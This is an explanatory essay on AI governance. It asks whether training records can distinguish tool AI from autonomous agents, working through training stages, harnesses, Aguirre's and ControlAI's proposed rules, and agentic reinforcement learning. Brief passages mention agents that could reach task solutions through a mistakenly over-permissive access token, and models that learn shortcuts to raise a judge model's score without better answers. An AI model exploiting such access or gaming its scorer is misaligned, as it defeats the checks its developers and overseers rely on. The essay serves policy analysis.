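# Can training records still tell an AI tool from an AI agent?

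## What is a tool, what is an agent, and how is a language model trained?

Tool AI answers questions or gives assistance, while a person decides what to do and does it. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. A chatbot that suggests a correction to a computer program is a tool, while software that finds the fault, rewrites the program and tests the result on its own is an agent. Some proposals for governing AI would let developers build tools but not general-purpose agents, so someone would have to check which one a developer is making. They could examine the training records, which include data, code, logs and saved copies of the model. But these records may no longer be enough to tell a tool from an agent, because developers now train many chat products and coding assistants with the method that produces agents.

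The word "tool" has two meanings in this field. A *tool system*, which a tools-only rule would permit, is a whole product that leaves the acting to people. Engineers also use "tool" for a program that a model can run, such as a search engine or a command line, and a *tool call* is the model's request to run one. Agents do most of their work through tool calls, so heavy "tool use" in a technical paper is a hint that the system is an agent.

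"Agent" is also hard to define. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast a model that reasons in a single pass over a fixed input with one that works in many steps and takes in feedback as it goes. Neither account mentions a person's approval, which is what matters to a regulator. A coding program that waits for a click before every command is a tool system, but the same program becomes an agent if the confirmations are switched off. The label "assistant" doesn't help either, because van Duijn and colleagues class medical and trading assistants as agents.

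### Where the distinction came from

The distinction entered the debate about AI risk through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the institute, which worked on making advanced AI "friendly", partly for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

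Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can take or reject for another. He described both tools and agents as pairs of instructions, which a discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces in full. The first instruction, which tools and agents share, is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The second tells a tool to summarise the calculation for its user, or an agent to execute A. Programmers can choose either second step if it can be separated from the first, and Karnofsky thought it could be in most or all modern software. He also thought tools were far safer, because neither of their instructions includes a goal that tricking the user would serve.

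Even his original tool could perhaps make a few safe, predetermined tool calls, such as Google queries, to gather more data. He expected people to loosen the limits once a given kind of query had proved harmless.

Commenters replied that if the second step is so easy to swap, people will swap it. A system administrator described routinely writing a script that answers a question, then giving it the power to act once its answers were reliable. "Question-answerer->tool->agent is a natural progression", the administrator wrote. Another commenter worried about plans too big and complicated for the user to understand, where the person still carries out every step but no longer decides anything. This second objection is a harder problem for a definition based on who approves what.

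Karnofsky's version conveniently put the difference between a tool and an agent in a line of source code, which an inspector could read. A language model has no "display" or "execute" line. Its behaviour comes from training, so anyone hoping to find the difference has to look at its training.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Commercial firms seldom publish the whole procedure, but two open releases show more of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) releases the data, code, checkpoints and logs for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the largest with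 about 375 billion weights.

**Pretraining** comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code and scientific papers, and each update makes the correct next token a little more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and facts but mostly just continues the text it is given. The records from this stage are the corpus, the code that filtered it, a log of the prediction error, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Even an open project discards some of these records. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, then deleted older ones to save space, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps.

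**Mid-training** continues the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the name reportedly dates from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as a bridge to later training. During mid-training, developers strengthen the model's mathematics, coding and reasoning and lengthen the input it can handle. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens to mid-train K2-Horizon's largest model. The team also mixed in *trajectories*, full records of agents at work, from the start of the stage.

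Mid-training has the same objective as pretraining, so its log of prediction errors looks much the same. An inspector needs the data to tell that the model has been learning from agents. The K2-Horizon release includes 380 checkpoints spanning every stage, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories, but its 21.6 terabytes of training data all come from pretraining. For the later stages, the team published programs that can regenerate the data. The Olmo release includes the named data sets from its later stages.

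**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate recorded examples of the behaviour the developer wants. An example may be a question with a good answer, or a task with a series of tool calls that completes it. The main records from this stage are the examples and who or what wrote them. The K2 Team, for instance, generated most of its examples with two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. In a variant called *on-policy distillation*, the student model produces its own outputs and a teacher model grades them word by word. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from people's or other models' judgements of which answer is better.

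A model can learn to carry out long tasks by imitation alone. Two of the K2-Horizon models, with 32 and 36 billion weights, had no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-weight model still completes 62.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which a model operates a live command line over dozens of turns.

In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task instead of copying an example. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The reasoning copy wrote a single answer to each problem, while the search, knowledge-work and tool-use copies worked through many rounds of tool calls. All five copies used variants of one algorithm. The team then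 merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, so the final model comes from both single-answer training and agent training.

RL leaves a record of the tasks, the scoring scripts, the instructions for any judging model, and the model's attempts. This is the most informative training record, though developers trim it too. The K2 archive keeps each attempt's messages, tool calls and reasoning but drops the raw responses. An RL record may also cover a very short period. RL on the largest K2-Horizon model took 4.7 days. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

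The order of the stages is only a convention. Van Duijn and colleagues put fine-tuning before RL, as most textbooks would. The K2 Team put its main round of fine-tuning last, to repair weaknesses that remained after RL.

### One bug, fixed two ways

Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February. A user pastes the complaint and the file that checks dates into a chat window. The model replies that the check ignores leap years and provides a corrected version. The user judges it plausible, copies it into the repository (the collection of files that makes up the program) and runs the program's tests. If two tests still fail because another file contains a second copy of the faulty check, the user comes back and asks again. This is a tool system, because the model only produces text.

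A *harness* connects the model to the repository. It is ordinary software that gives a model tool calls, memory and a loop in which to keep working. The harness sends the model the complaint and a list of permitted calls: read a file, edit a file, run a command. The model responds with a call to search the files for "February". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. The model's next calls open the file, edit the check and run the tests. Two tests fail. The harness adds the error messages to the text, and the model responds with another search, which finds the second copy. The model edits that too, the tests pass, and it outputs a message that the work is complete. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* explains that a harness can stop on such a message, on a successful test run, or after a maximum number of steps. The user receives a repaired program without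 having approved any of the steps.

For training, developers repeat this scene thousands of times with no user present. The *environment* is the setting in which the model acts, here a copy of the repository with a command line and the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which accompanies an open release of such environments, describes a good one as a meaningful task with a reliable verifier. Each attempt gets its own copy so that its file changes don't interfere with other attempts. An environment can give the model more access than its builders intended. The K2 Team gave its training environments an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, and by mistake the token also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

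A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: the complaint, every request the model made, and everything that came back. The model often writes only a small part of it. In the K2 search training, tools produced about 84% of a typical trajectory. The *reward* is the attempt's score, for instance 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

Developers can also use RL to train the single-answer version. The model writes one correction, a script applies it to a copy of the repository and runs the tests, and the outcome is the reward. Records of both kinds of training would therefore contain repositories, tests and reward scripts. According to Wolfe, the mechanics of RL are similar in the two cases, and the main difference is whether an attempt consists of one output or of many outputs with results from the environment in between. In the records for the calendar bug, a reader can look for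 the two failed tests inside the trajectory. They appear there in agent training, where the model can respond to them, while in single-answer training they affect only the score.

### One model, two harnesses

van Duijn and colleagues reduce the construction of an agent to a formula: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates the model, the harness and the product, and points out that two products with the same model underneath can feel completely different. One set of weights can answer the calendar question in a chat window and also run the loop in the repository. The harness has taken over the job of Karnofsky's second instruction. A proposed edit either appears on a screen or goes to a program that carries it out.

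His first instruction fits the loop less well because it relies on a data set that stays fixed while the program calculates. In the loop, each action brings in new data for the next calculation.

Once there is a loop, how much the choice of harness matters depends on what one measures. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a test of two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, but success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, and most of those gaps could have been chance. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Sydney Lewis (2026) changed only how the harness shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work, and found a large effect on tasks that strained the model's input limit.

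A model can also be better prepared for one harness than for another. The K2 Team tested successive checkpoints of its largest model in a harness called Terminus-2, which keeps a command-line session open, so a command can hang and leave the model waiting. Neither mid-training nor RL had included any examples from this harness. After mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a run of five or more turns in which the model kept trying to interrupt or quit, and after RL the figure was still 11.6%. It fell below 1% after fine-tuning on examples that included Terminus-2 sessions, in which the recorded agent usually waited. Over the same three checkpoints, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 37.8% to 46.1% to 70.2%. The larger gain came with fine-tuning, though that stage also taught the model many other things. Even before RL, and in a harness new to it, the model completed more than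 a third of the tasks as an agent.

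## What would a tools-only rule ask an inspector to see?

K2-Horizon's largest model can answer questions in a chat window or work through Terminal-Bench tasks without supervision. A law that permits tools and forbids agents therefore has to specify which facts about a model determine whether it is a tool or an agent.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre works out a set of such rules. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He splits "AGI", usually short for artificial general intelligence, into three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is the ability to adapt to a broad range of tasks, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A self-driving car has autonomy without much generality. Aguirre thinks the most serious risks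 come from systems that combine high levels of all three, because they could replace people wholesale and nobody could reliably control them. He wants governments to block that combination and let companies build most other AI systems.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give tests for intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must match them across a broad range of tasks. It is strongly general if it handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform," many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, passes only the test for generality.

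The phrase "can easily be made to perform" in Aguirre's test changes the result for many products. A coding program that waits for a click before every command already counts as autonomous if it works well without the clicks, because the click requirement is easy to switch off.

The legal requirements depend on how many of the three properties are strong in a system. With one, a developer can train the system freely but may need official approval to deploy it. With two, as in a brilliant and general "oracle" that only answers questions, the developer must register the training with a national authority and, before deployment, obtain independent audits and an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level. With all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and deployment requires a guaranteed limit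 on the risk and an off switch that nobody can remove. The tiers prohibit outright only systems that exceed a limit on computing power, although Aguirre describes his plan as a prohibition on full AGI.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers would pay for harm even if nobody proved fault, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Companies would then probably hold off until they could make such a system safe. A developer can escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or "passive". A passive system has very little ability to carry out complex multi-step tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve that claim, and the training records are an obvious place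 to look for evidence.

Aguirre also requires "meaningful human control", which has two parts in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe the number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote, engineers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

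Aguirre's "Tool AI" is a wider class than the tool systems defined earlier because he allows some autonomy under guarantees. The examples in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* include advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". His rules would let an auction-bidding program run all night. An inspector would look for *general-purpose* agents, and Aguirre admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a deliberately weakened ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

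Aguirre's backstop is two limits on computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips. If one model's outputs are used to train a second, the first model's training counts towards the second's total. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

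Inspectors could measure compute far more easily than autonomy, and some draft treaties, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rely on compute. But the same amount of compute can produce a tool or an agent. By the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token, pretraining and mid-training K2-Horizon's largest model would have taken at most 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of Aguirre's cap. Aguirre's accounting would add the training of the two models that wrote most of its fine-tuning examples, but even that total would not measure how well the model works as an agent.

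### Bans on particular capabilities

The campaign group ControlAI would ban AI systems based on what they can do. Its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, none that can break out of their environment, none without known bounds, and a limit that keeps general intelligence below superhuman level.

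The critic's complaint is about the ban on AIs improving AIs. The plan forbids an AI to have "a major role" in such research but lets a coding assistant correct typos or write trivial functions. Many programmers already have an assistant draft a new function, which they then edit. The critic doubts that anyone can draw a line between major and minor help without making the rule unworkable or useless.

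In the discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's side replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. A commenter asked whether that includes nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It does, since every stage of training described earlier adjusts weights by optimisation. An inspector could confirm within minutes that a developer has made a found system, but this wouldn't distinguish an agent from a chat model, because both are found systems.

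By 2026 ControlAI had turned its ideas into a draft law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. MLex (2026) reported its publication in September in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced the bill in Parliament. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law without government support.

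The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It lists four "precursor skills" that indicate a system is getting close: attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The system must have each skill "independently", but it still counts as independent if people only give nominal approval or carry out steps at its direction. That would cover the case that worried one of Karnofsky's commenters, in which a person carries out every step of a plan too complicated to understand.

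*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American proposal by Sanders and Casar, would apply regardless of human involvement. It would outlaw any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers can easily modify to do so. A sufficiently capable oracle would therefore be illegal even if it only answered questions. Aguirre would allow it after registration and audits.

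### Four places to draw the line

Lawmakers can base a ban on the developer's purpose, the system's capability, how people use it, or how the developer trained it. ControlAI's draft uses all four in different clauses.

The draft's main offence is intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence. Evidence of that purpose comes from emails, budgets and witnesses. Two companies could carry out the same training for different stated reasons, and either could change its mind afterwards. The draft therefore also punishes recklessness, and it presumes that a substantial risk existed if the work materially improved a precursor skill. A prosecutor would often rely on evidence of capability instead.

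A capability test measures the danger most directly. Inspectors put the model in a harness, set it tasks and count how many it completes. A low score may only mean that they chose the wrong harness or stopped too early. Even a high score reveals the danger only after the developer has built the model. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would make companies demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Since nobody can test a model without running it in some form, part of that demonstration would have to rest on other evidence.

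Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would look at how systems operate. He considers computing power a misleading measure for agents that reason and plan while running, because the amount of computation this takes varies so much from model to model. Regulating use also appeals to people who want developers to be free to experiment, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules can burden companies as much as rules on models, and often more. Use is also hard to inspect, because a single set of weights may run on thousands of customers' machines, and each customer can change the settings after the inspector has left.

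Training happens earlier and in fewer places. ControlAI's draft would require the government to prescribe precautions for it. Developers would have to filter their data, make sure fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not reward behaviour that contributes to a precursor skill, and identify harmless-looking abilities that might carry over into dangerous ones. Ignoring these rules would be an offence even if no dangerous system resulted.

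A verifier has good reason to prefer this line because an inspector could apply it before a dangerous system exists. Aguirre warns that once a company has built a powerful system at great expense, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. An inspector who reads the planned tasks, environments and scoring scripts can object before the run starts. Inspections would have to be closely timed, because K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning took less than a week and an inspector who visited monthly could easily find only the finished product.

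Developers might also be able to prove that their training records are authentic. Aguirre describes "attested training", in which security features in the chips produce cryptographic proof that particular code, data and computing went into a model. A developer could not then train on one data set and show the inspector a harmless one instead. But the proof would not show what the model learned from the data. Any rule about training relies on predicting what the trained model will be able to do, and ControlAI acknowledges that this is difficult in its clause on abilities that carry over. For example, practice at repairing programs may also make a model better at breaking into them.

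### How four systems come out

The table shows how each of the four lines would classify a protein-structure predictor, a chat model without tool calls, a coding assistant whose user approves every edit, and the same assistant working unattended. For capability, it uses Aguirre's wording, "can easily be made to".

| System | Purpose | Capability | Use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
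| Chat model without tool calls | Tool | Agent, if it works well once someone adds a harness | Tool | Depends on what the records contain |
| Coding assistant, every edit approved | Tool or agent, if the developer sells both modes | Agent | Tool, if the approval is real | Identical to the unattended version |
| Same assistant, unattended | Tool or agent, if the developer sells both modes | Agent | Agent | Identical to the approved version |

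AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, is easy to classify as a tool. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and outputs the shape into which the protein should fold. A harness that ran it repeatedly would still collect only shapes. Aguirre lists it as strong in intelligence but not in generality. Being a tool does not necessarily make it harmless, and he would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive.

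The chat model takes no actions, so it is a tool if judged by how it is used. Whether it could become an agent depends on how well it would perform if it could make tool calls and run in a loop, which nobody can judge from the chat window. It might have been trained only to give single answers, or also trained for thousands of hours in code repositories.

The classification of the supervised coding assistant depends on how well people supervise it. A user who has clicked "accept" two hundred times may no longer be reading the edits. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. ControlAI's draft rules out "nominal or perfunctory" involvement but doesn't specify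 how a court would measure it. Usage logs could at least show how often people reject an edit. Training records don't contain that information, because the assistant was trained before these people used it.

The assistant is clearly an agent when it runs unattended. Yet the supervised and unattended versions can have the same weights and training records and differ only in a setting of the harness, in which case no inspection of the training could tell them apart. A rule about training must therefore permit both or forbid both. Forbidding both would deprive people of a supervised assistant of the kind that Aguirre lists as Tool AI. If the rule permits both, changing one setting turns the assistant into an agent, so a separate rule about use has to cover that setting.

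### The test for a separating feature

Training records could still distinguish prohibited runs, which prepare a model to work as a general-purpose agent, from permitted runs, which prepare one only to answer or assist. To tell them apart, an inspector needs a *separating feature*, something observable in only one kind of run and hard to remove or disguise.

Optimisation can't separate tools from agents because it is present in both. A developer's private intention might separate them perfectly, but an inspector can't see it. An inspector can see the setting that makes a coding assistant wait for approval, but the developer can change it after the inspection without spending money or losing performance. A feature is of little use to an inspector if a developer can get rid of it by renaming files or buying the same data from a supplier. The best feature would be one that a developer could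 remove only by giving up the abilities that make the model a good agent.

An inspector who relies on an imperfect feature can flag a permitted system as prohibited (a *false alarm*) or pass a prohibited system as permitted (a *missed case*). Suppose that 10 of 100 training runs produce prohibited agents, and that a feature appears in nine of those and in 18 of the other 90. The inspector catches nine of the ten agents, but 18 of the 27 flagged runs are permitted. This feature could help the inspector decide which runs to examine more closely, but it could not support a criminal conviction by itself. Aguirre holds that definitions for prohibited development should be as crisp as possible, while rules for managing permitted systems can have grey areas.

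## How are reasoning models trained, and when did tool use enter?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length, in a *chain of thought*, before it gives its answer. In 2024 an inspector could easily have classified one as a tool. It answered questions and took no actions, and the records of its reinforcement learning contained problems, written answers and marks. By January 2026 one company had trained a model, also called a reasoning model, in more than 10,000 environments. This change matters for a tools-only rule because reasoning models run inside ordinary chat products, which most people would expect the rule to permit.

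### One long answer and a checker

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first well-known reasoning model. OpenAI used RL to improve the model's chain of thought, so that it learned to break problems down, correct its mistakes and drop an approach that wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method and showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

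The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers applied reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. They gave the model a question and told it to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separately marked sections. A simple program scored the result. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it compiled the model's program and ran tests on it. A second score, with equal weight, rewarded the correct layout.

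The researchers did not score the model's reasoning. They had found that when a second model does the scoring, the model in training tends to find shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers. A fixed checker is harder to exploit, but it works only where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

The first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, at first up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to twice that. Each training step used 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so the checker scored more than five million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative methods, although the researchers had shown it no examples of this. Its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. The team then added rounds of fine-tuning and RL on more general material to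 make R1.

R1 was a tool rather than an agent in nearly every respect. It could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues had also done little RL on software engineering, because each attempt takes so long to evaluate, and they reported no large improvement over DeepSeek's previous model on these tasks. They listed both as limitations and expected to fix them. They wrote that an environment for tool use was "not hard to build" and that future versions could evaluate attempts asynchronously, so that training would not have to wait for the slowest one.

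### How the scores change the model

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that needed more memory. The "policy" is the model, and "group-relative" means the algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them are right. The checker gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

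advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Next, the training program divides the probability of each attempt under the current weights by its probability under the weights that produced it. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage, averages the results over the group, and adjusts the weights to raise the average. That makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces any clumsy steps in a right answer. Over thousands of questions, training strengthens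 habits that tend to lead to right answers more than it weakens them.

Two restraints keep each update small. The first, *clipping*, stops rewarding a change once the ratio has moved too far from 1. With a limit of 0.2, for example, once a right answer has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain. Guo and colleagues used a looser limit of 10 in R1's first round of RL, because a tight one kept the model from learning from many tokens. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which Guo and colleagues replaced every 400 steps.

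The size of the advantages depends on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so developers look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dividing by 0.33 triples the differences between scores, while dividing by 0.5 only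 doubles them. DeepSeek's later formula leaves out the division, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO needs several attempts at the same task and a score for each. The formula doesn't depend on whether the task is mathematical or whether the model wrote its attempt in one go. A tool call is also text, so the same update can make a useful search request more likely, with some changes for attempts that span many steps. An inspector who found GRPO in a developer's code would therefore learn very little about whether the model was a tool or an agent. DeepSeek used it to train R1, which could not run a search, and later to train a successor on tens of thousands of agent tasks.

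### Tool calls inside the chain of thought

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could use and combine all the tools in ChatGPT, including web search and a Python interpreter. OpenAI had used RL to teach them how and when to call tools, and had increased the computing power for RL about tenfold.

OpenAI gives the example of a question about how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from the utilities, write a Python program to forecast usage, draw a graph and explain the result. If the first search turns up little, it can try another. The model makes these tool calls while it reasons. According to the system card, OpenAI's account of the two models' abilities and risks, it may also crop or transform an image while thinking about it.

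o3 is an agent on a small scale, with few ways to affect the world beyond the conversation. It decides what to search for, reads the results and decides what to do next, and nobody approves the individual searches. Karnofsky's original tool, by contrast, might have made a few predetermined Google queries. To the user, o3 still looks like a tool system because it takes a question and returns an answer, usually in less than a minute. OpenAI called it a step towards a ChatGPT that carries out tasks independently on the user's behalf.

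### DeepSeek's 1,800 environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows in far more detail how a developer combines the two kinds of training. DeepSeek released the model in December 2025 and reported that post-training used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. That share includes RL on mathematics as well as on agent tasks. The company trained the model on agent tasks, reasoning problems and human preferences in a single RL stage, still using GRPO, because training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

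There were about 85,000 agent tasks. About 50,000 required the model to search the web, and 25,000 required it to fix bugs in real software repositories. Another 5,900 were problems in mathematics, logic and data science that it could solve by running code. The remaining 4,400 were general tasks in 1,827 artificial environments built by another AI agent.

That agent started with a category such as travel planning. It gathered data from the internet into a database and wrote functions to look things up, for example all the hotels in a given city. It then invented a task, a solution and a program to check solutions, and repeatedly made the task harder. The solution could reach the data only through the functions, so a model could not complete the task without tool calls. DeepSeek discarded any task that its model failed in all 100 attempts.

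In one of these tasks, a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou. No hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and the second day's meal budget depends on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes many lookups, but a program can easily check a finished plan. The itinerary is advice that the traveller is free to ignore. Giving such advice is typical of a tool system, yet the model learned to do it through agentic RL.

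DeepSeek first had to use instructions to get the model to reason and make tool calls in the same attempt, since its existing examples showed only one or the other. The paper illustrates this with three versions of the instructions for the same exercise, swapping neighbouring items in a list. The first asks the model to reason and then answer, the second lets it run code, and the third lets it run code up to 20 times while it reasons. The model did not follow the third version reliably, but even occasional successes gave RL something to reinforce. An inspector who read only the list of exercises could not tell which were for agent training.

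### A "reasoning model" trained in 10,000 environments

The Chinese delivery company Meituan went further the following month. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 560 billion weights as a "reasoning model", but Meituan trained it in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains. The training system ran up to 32,000 environments at once on roughly 400 machines. Meituan used the asynchronous approach that Guo and colleagues had proposed, which made training two to four times faster.

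Meituan's team also built environments automatically. Its software turned a short description of a domain into a database and more than 60 functions, and recorded which functions depended on the results of others. It then picked a chain of functions and wrote a task that required them. Each environment had at least 20 functions. The team later made some function calls fail or return partial results, and made some simulated users unclear about what they wanted.

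Before RL, the team converted tutorials and other written instructions into artificial trajectories for mid-training, because ordinary text contains few examples of someone making a long series of tool calls. The RL algorithm was closely related to GRPO and, like GRPO, scored each attempt against others at the same task.

Meituan's count of 10,000 environments and DeepSeek's count of 1,827 are hard to compare. Each of Meituan's artificial environments is a single task, while DeepSeek's contain more than two tasks on average. DeepSeek's count also leaves out the tens of thousands of environments it built for code repair. A legal limit on the number of environments would have to define what counts as an environment.

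### Why developers made the change

A model without tools has to rely on what it learned in training. OpenAI wanted its models to answer questions that need current information and to adjust when a search turned up something unexpected. Meituan's team argued that reasoning alone was approaching its limits and that further progress would come from interaction with an environment. DeepSeek also had a commercial motive, because open models were falling behind closed ones on agent tasks and it wanted to catch up.

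Models often score much higher on tests when they can call tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25.1% without tools and 40.8% with search. The five other models in DeepSeek's comparison gained 8 to 21 percentage points. But each pair of scores comes from the same trained model with and without search, so the gain does not measure how much agent training contributed. Search can also inflate a score, since the answer may be online. OpenAI blocked some websites during its tests and used another model to detect copied answers. It also advised against comparing o3's 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, achieved with Python, with the scores of models without Python.

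Comparisons of the same model before and after RL are more informative. After RL, Meituan's model improved from 78.8 to 88.2 on τ²-Bench, where a model handles customer-service requests for shops, airlines and phone companies, and from 10.0 to 29.3 on VitaBench, another test of tool use. Training with the deliberate faults also helped. On a version of VitaBench with similar faults, a model trained with them scored 20.5, compared with 13.3 for one trained without them.

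To test whether such skills carry over to new settings, DeepSeek trained a fine-tuned version of V3.2 with RL on only the artificial general tasks. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench and on two tests that connect it to real software services, none of which had appeared in its training. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose agent training covered only search and code, did not improve on these tests. The variety of environments therefore seems to matter, which gives developers a reason to train even a narrow-looking product on a broad range of agent work.

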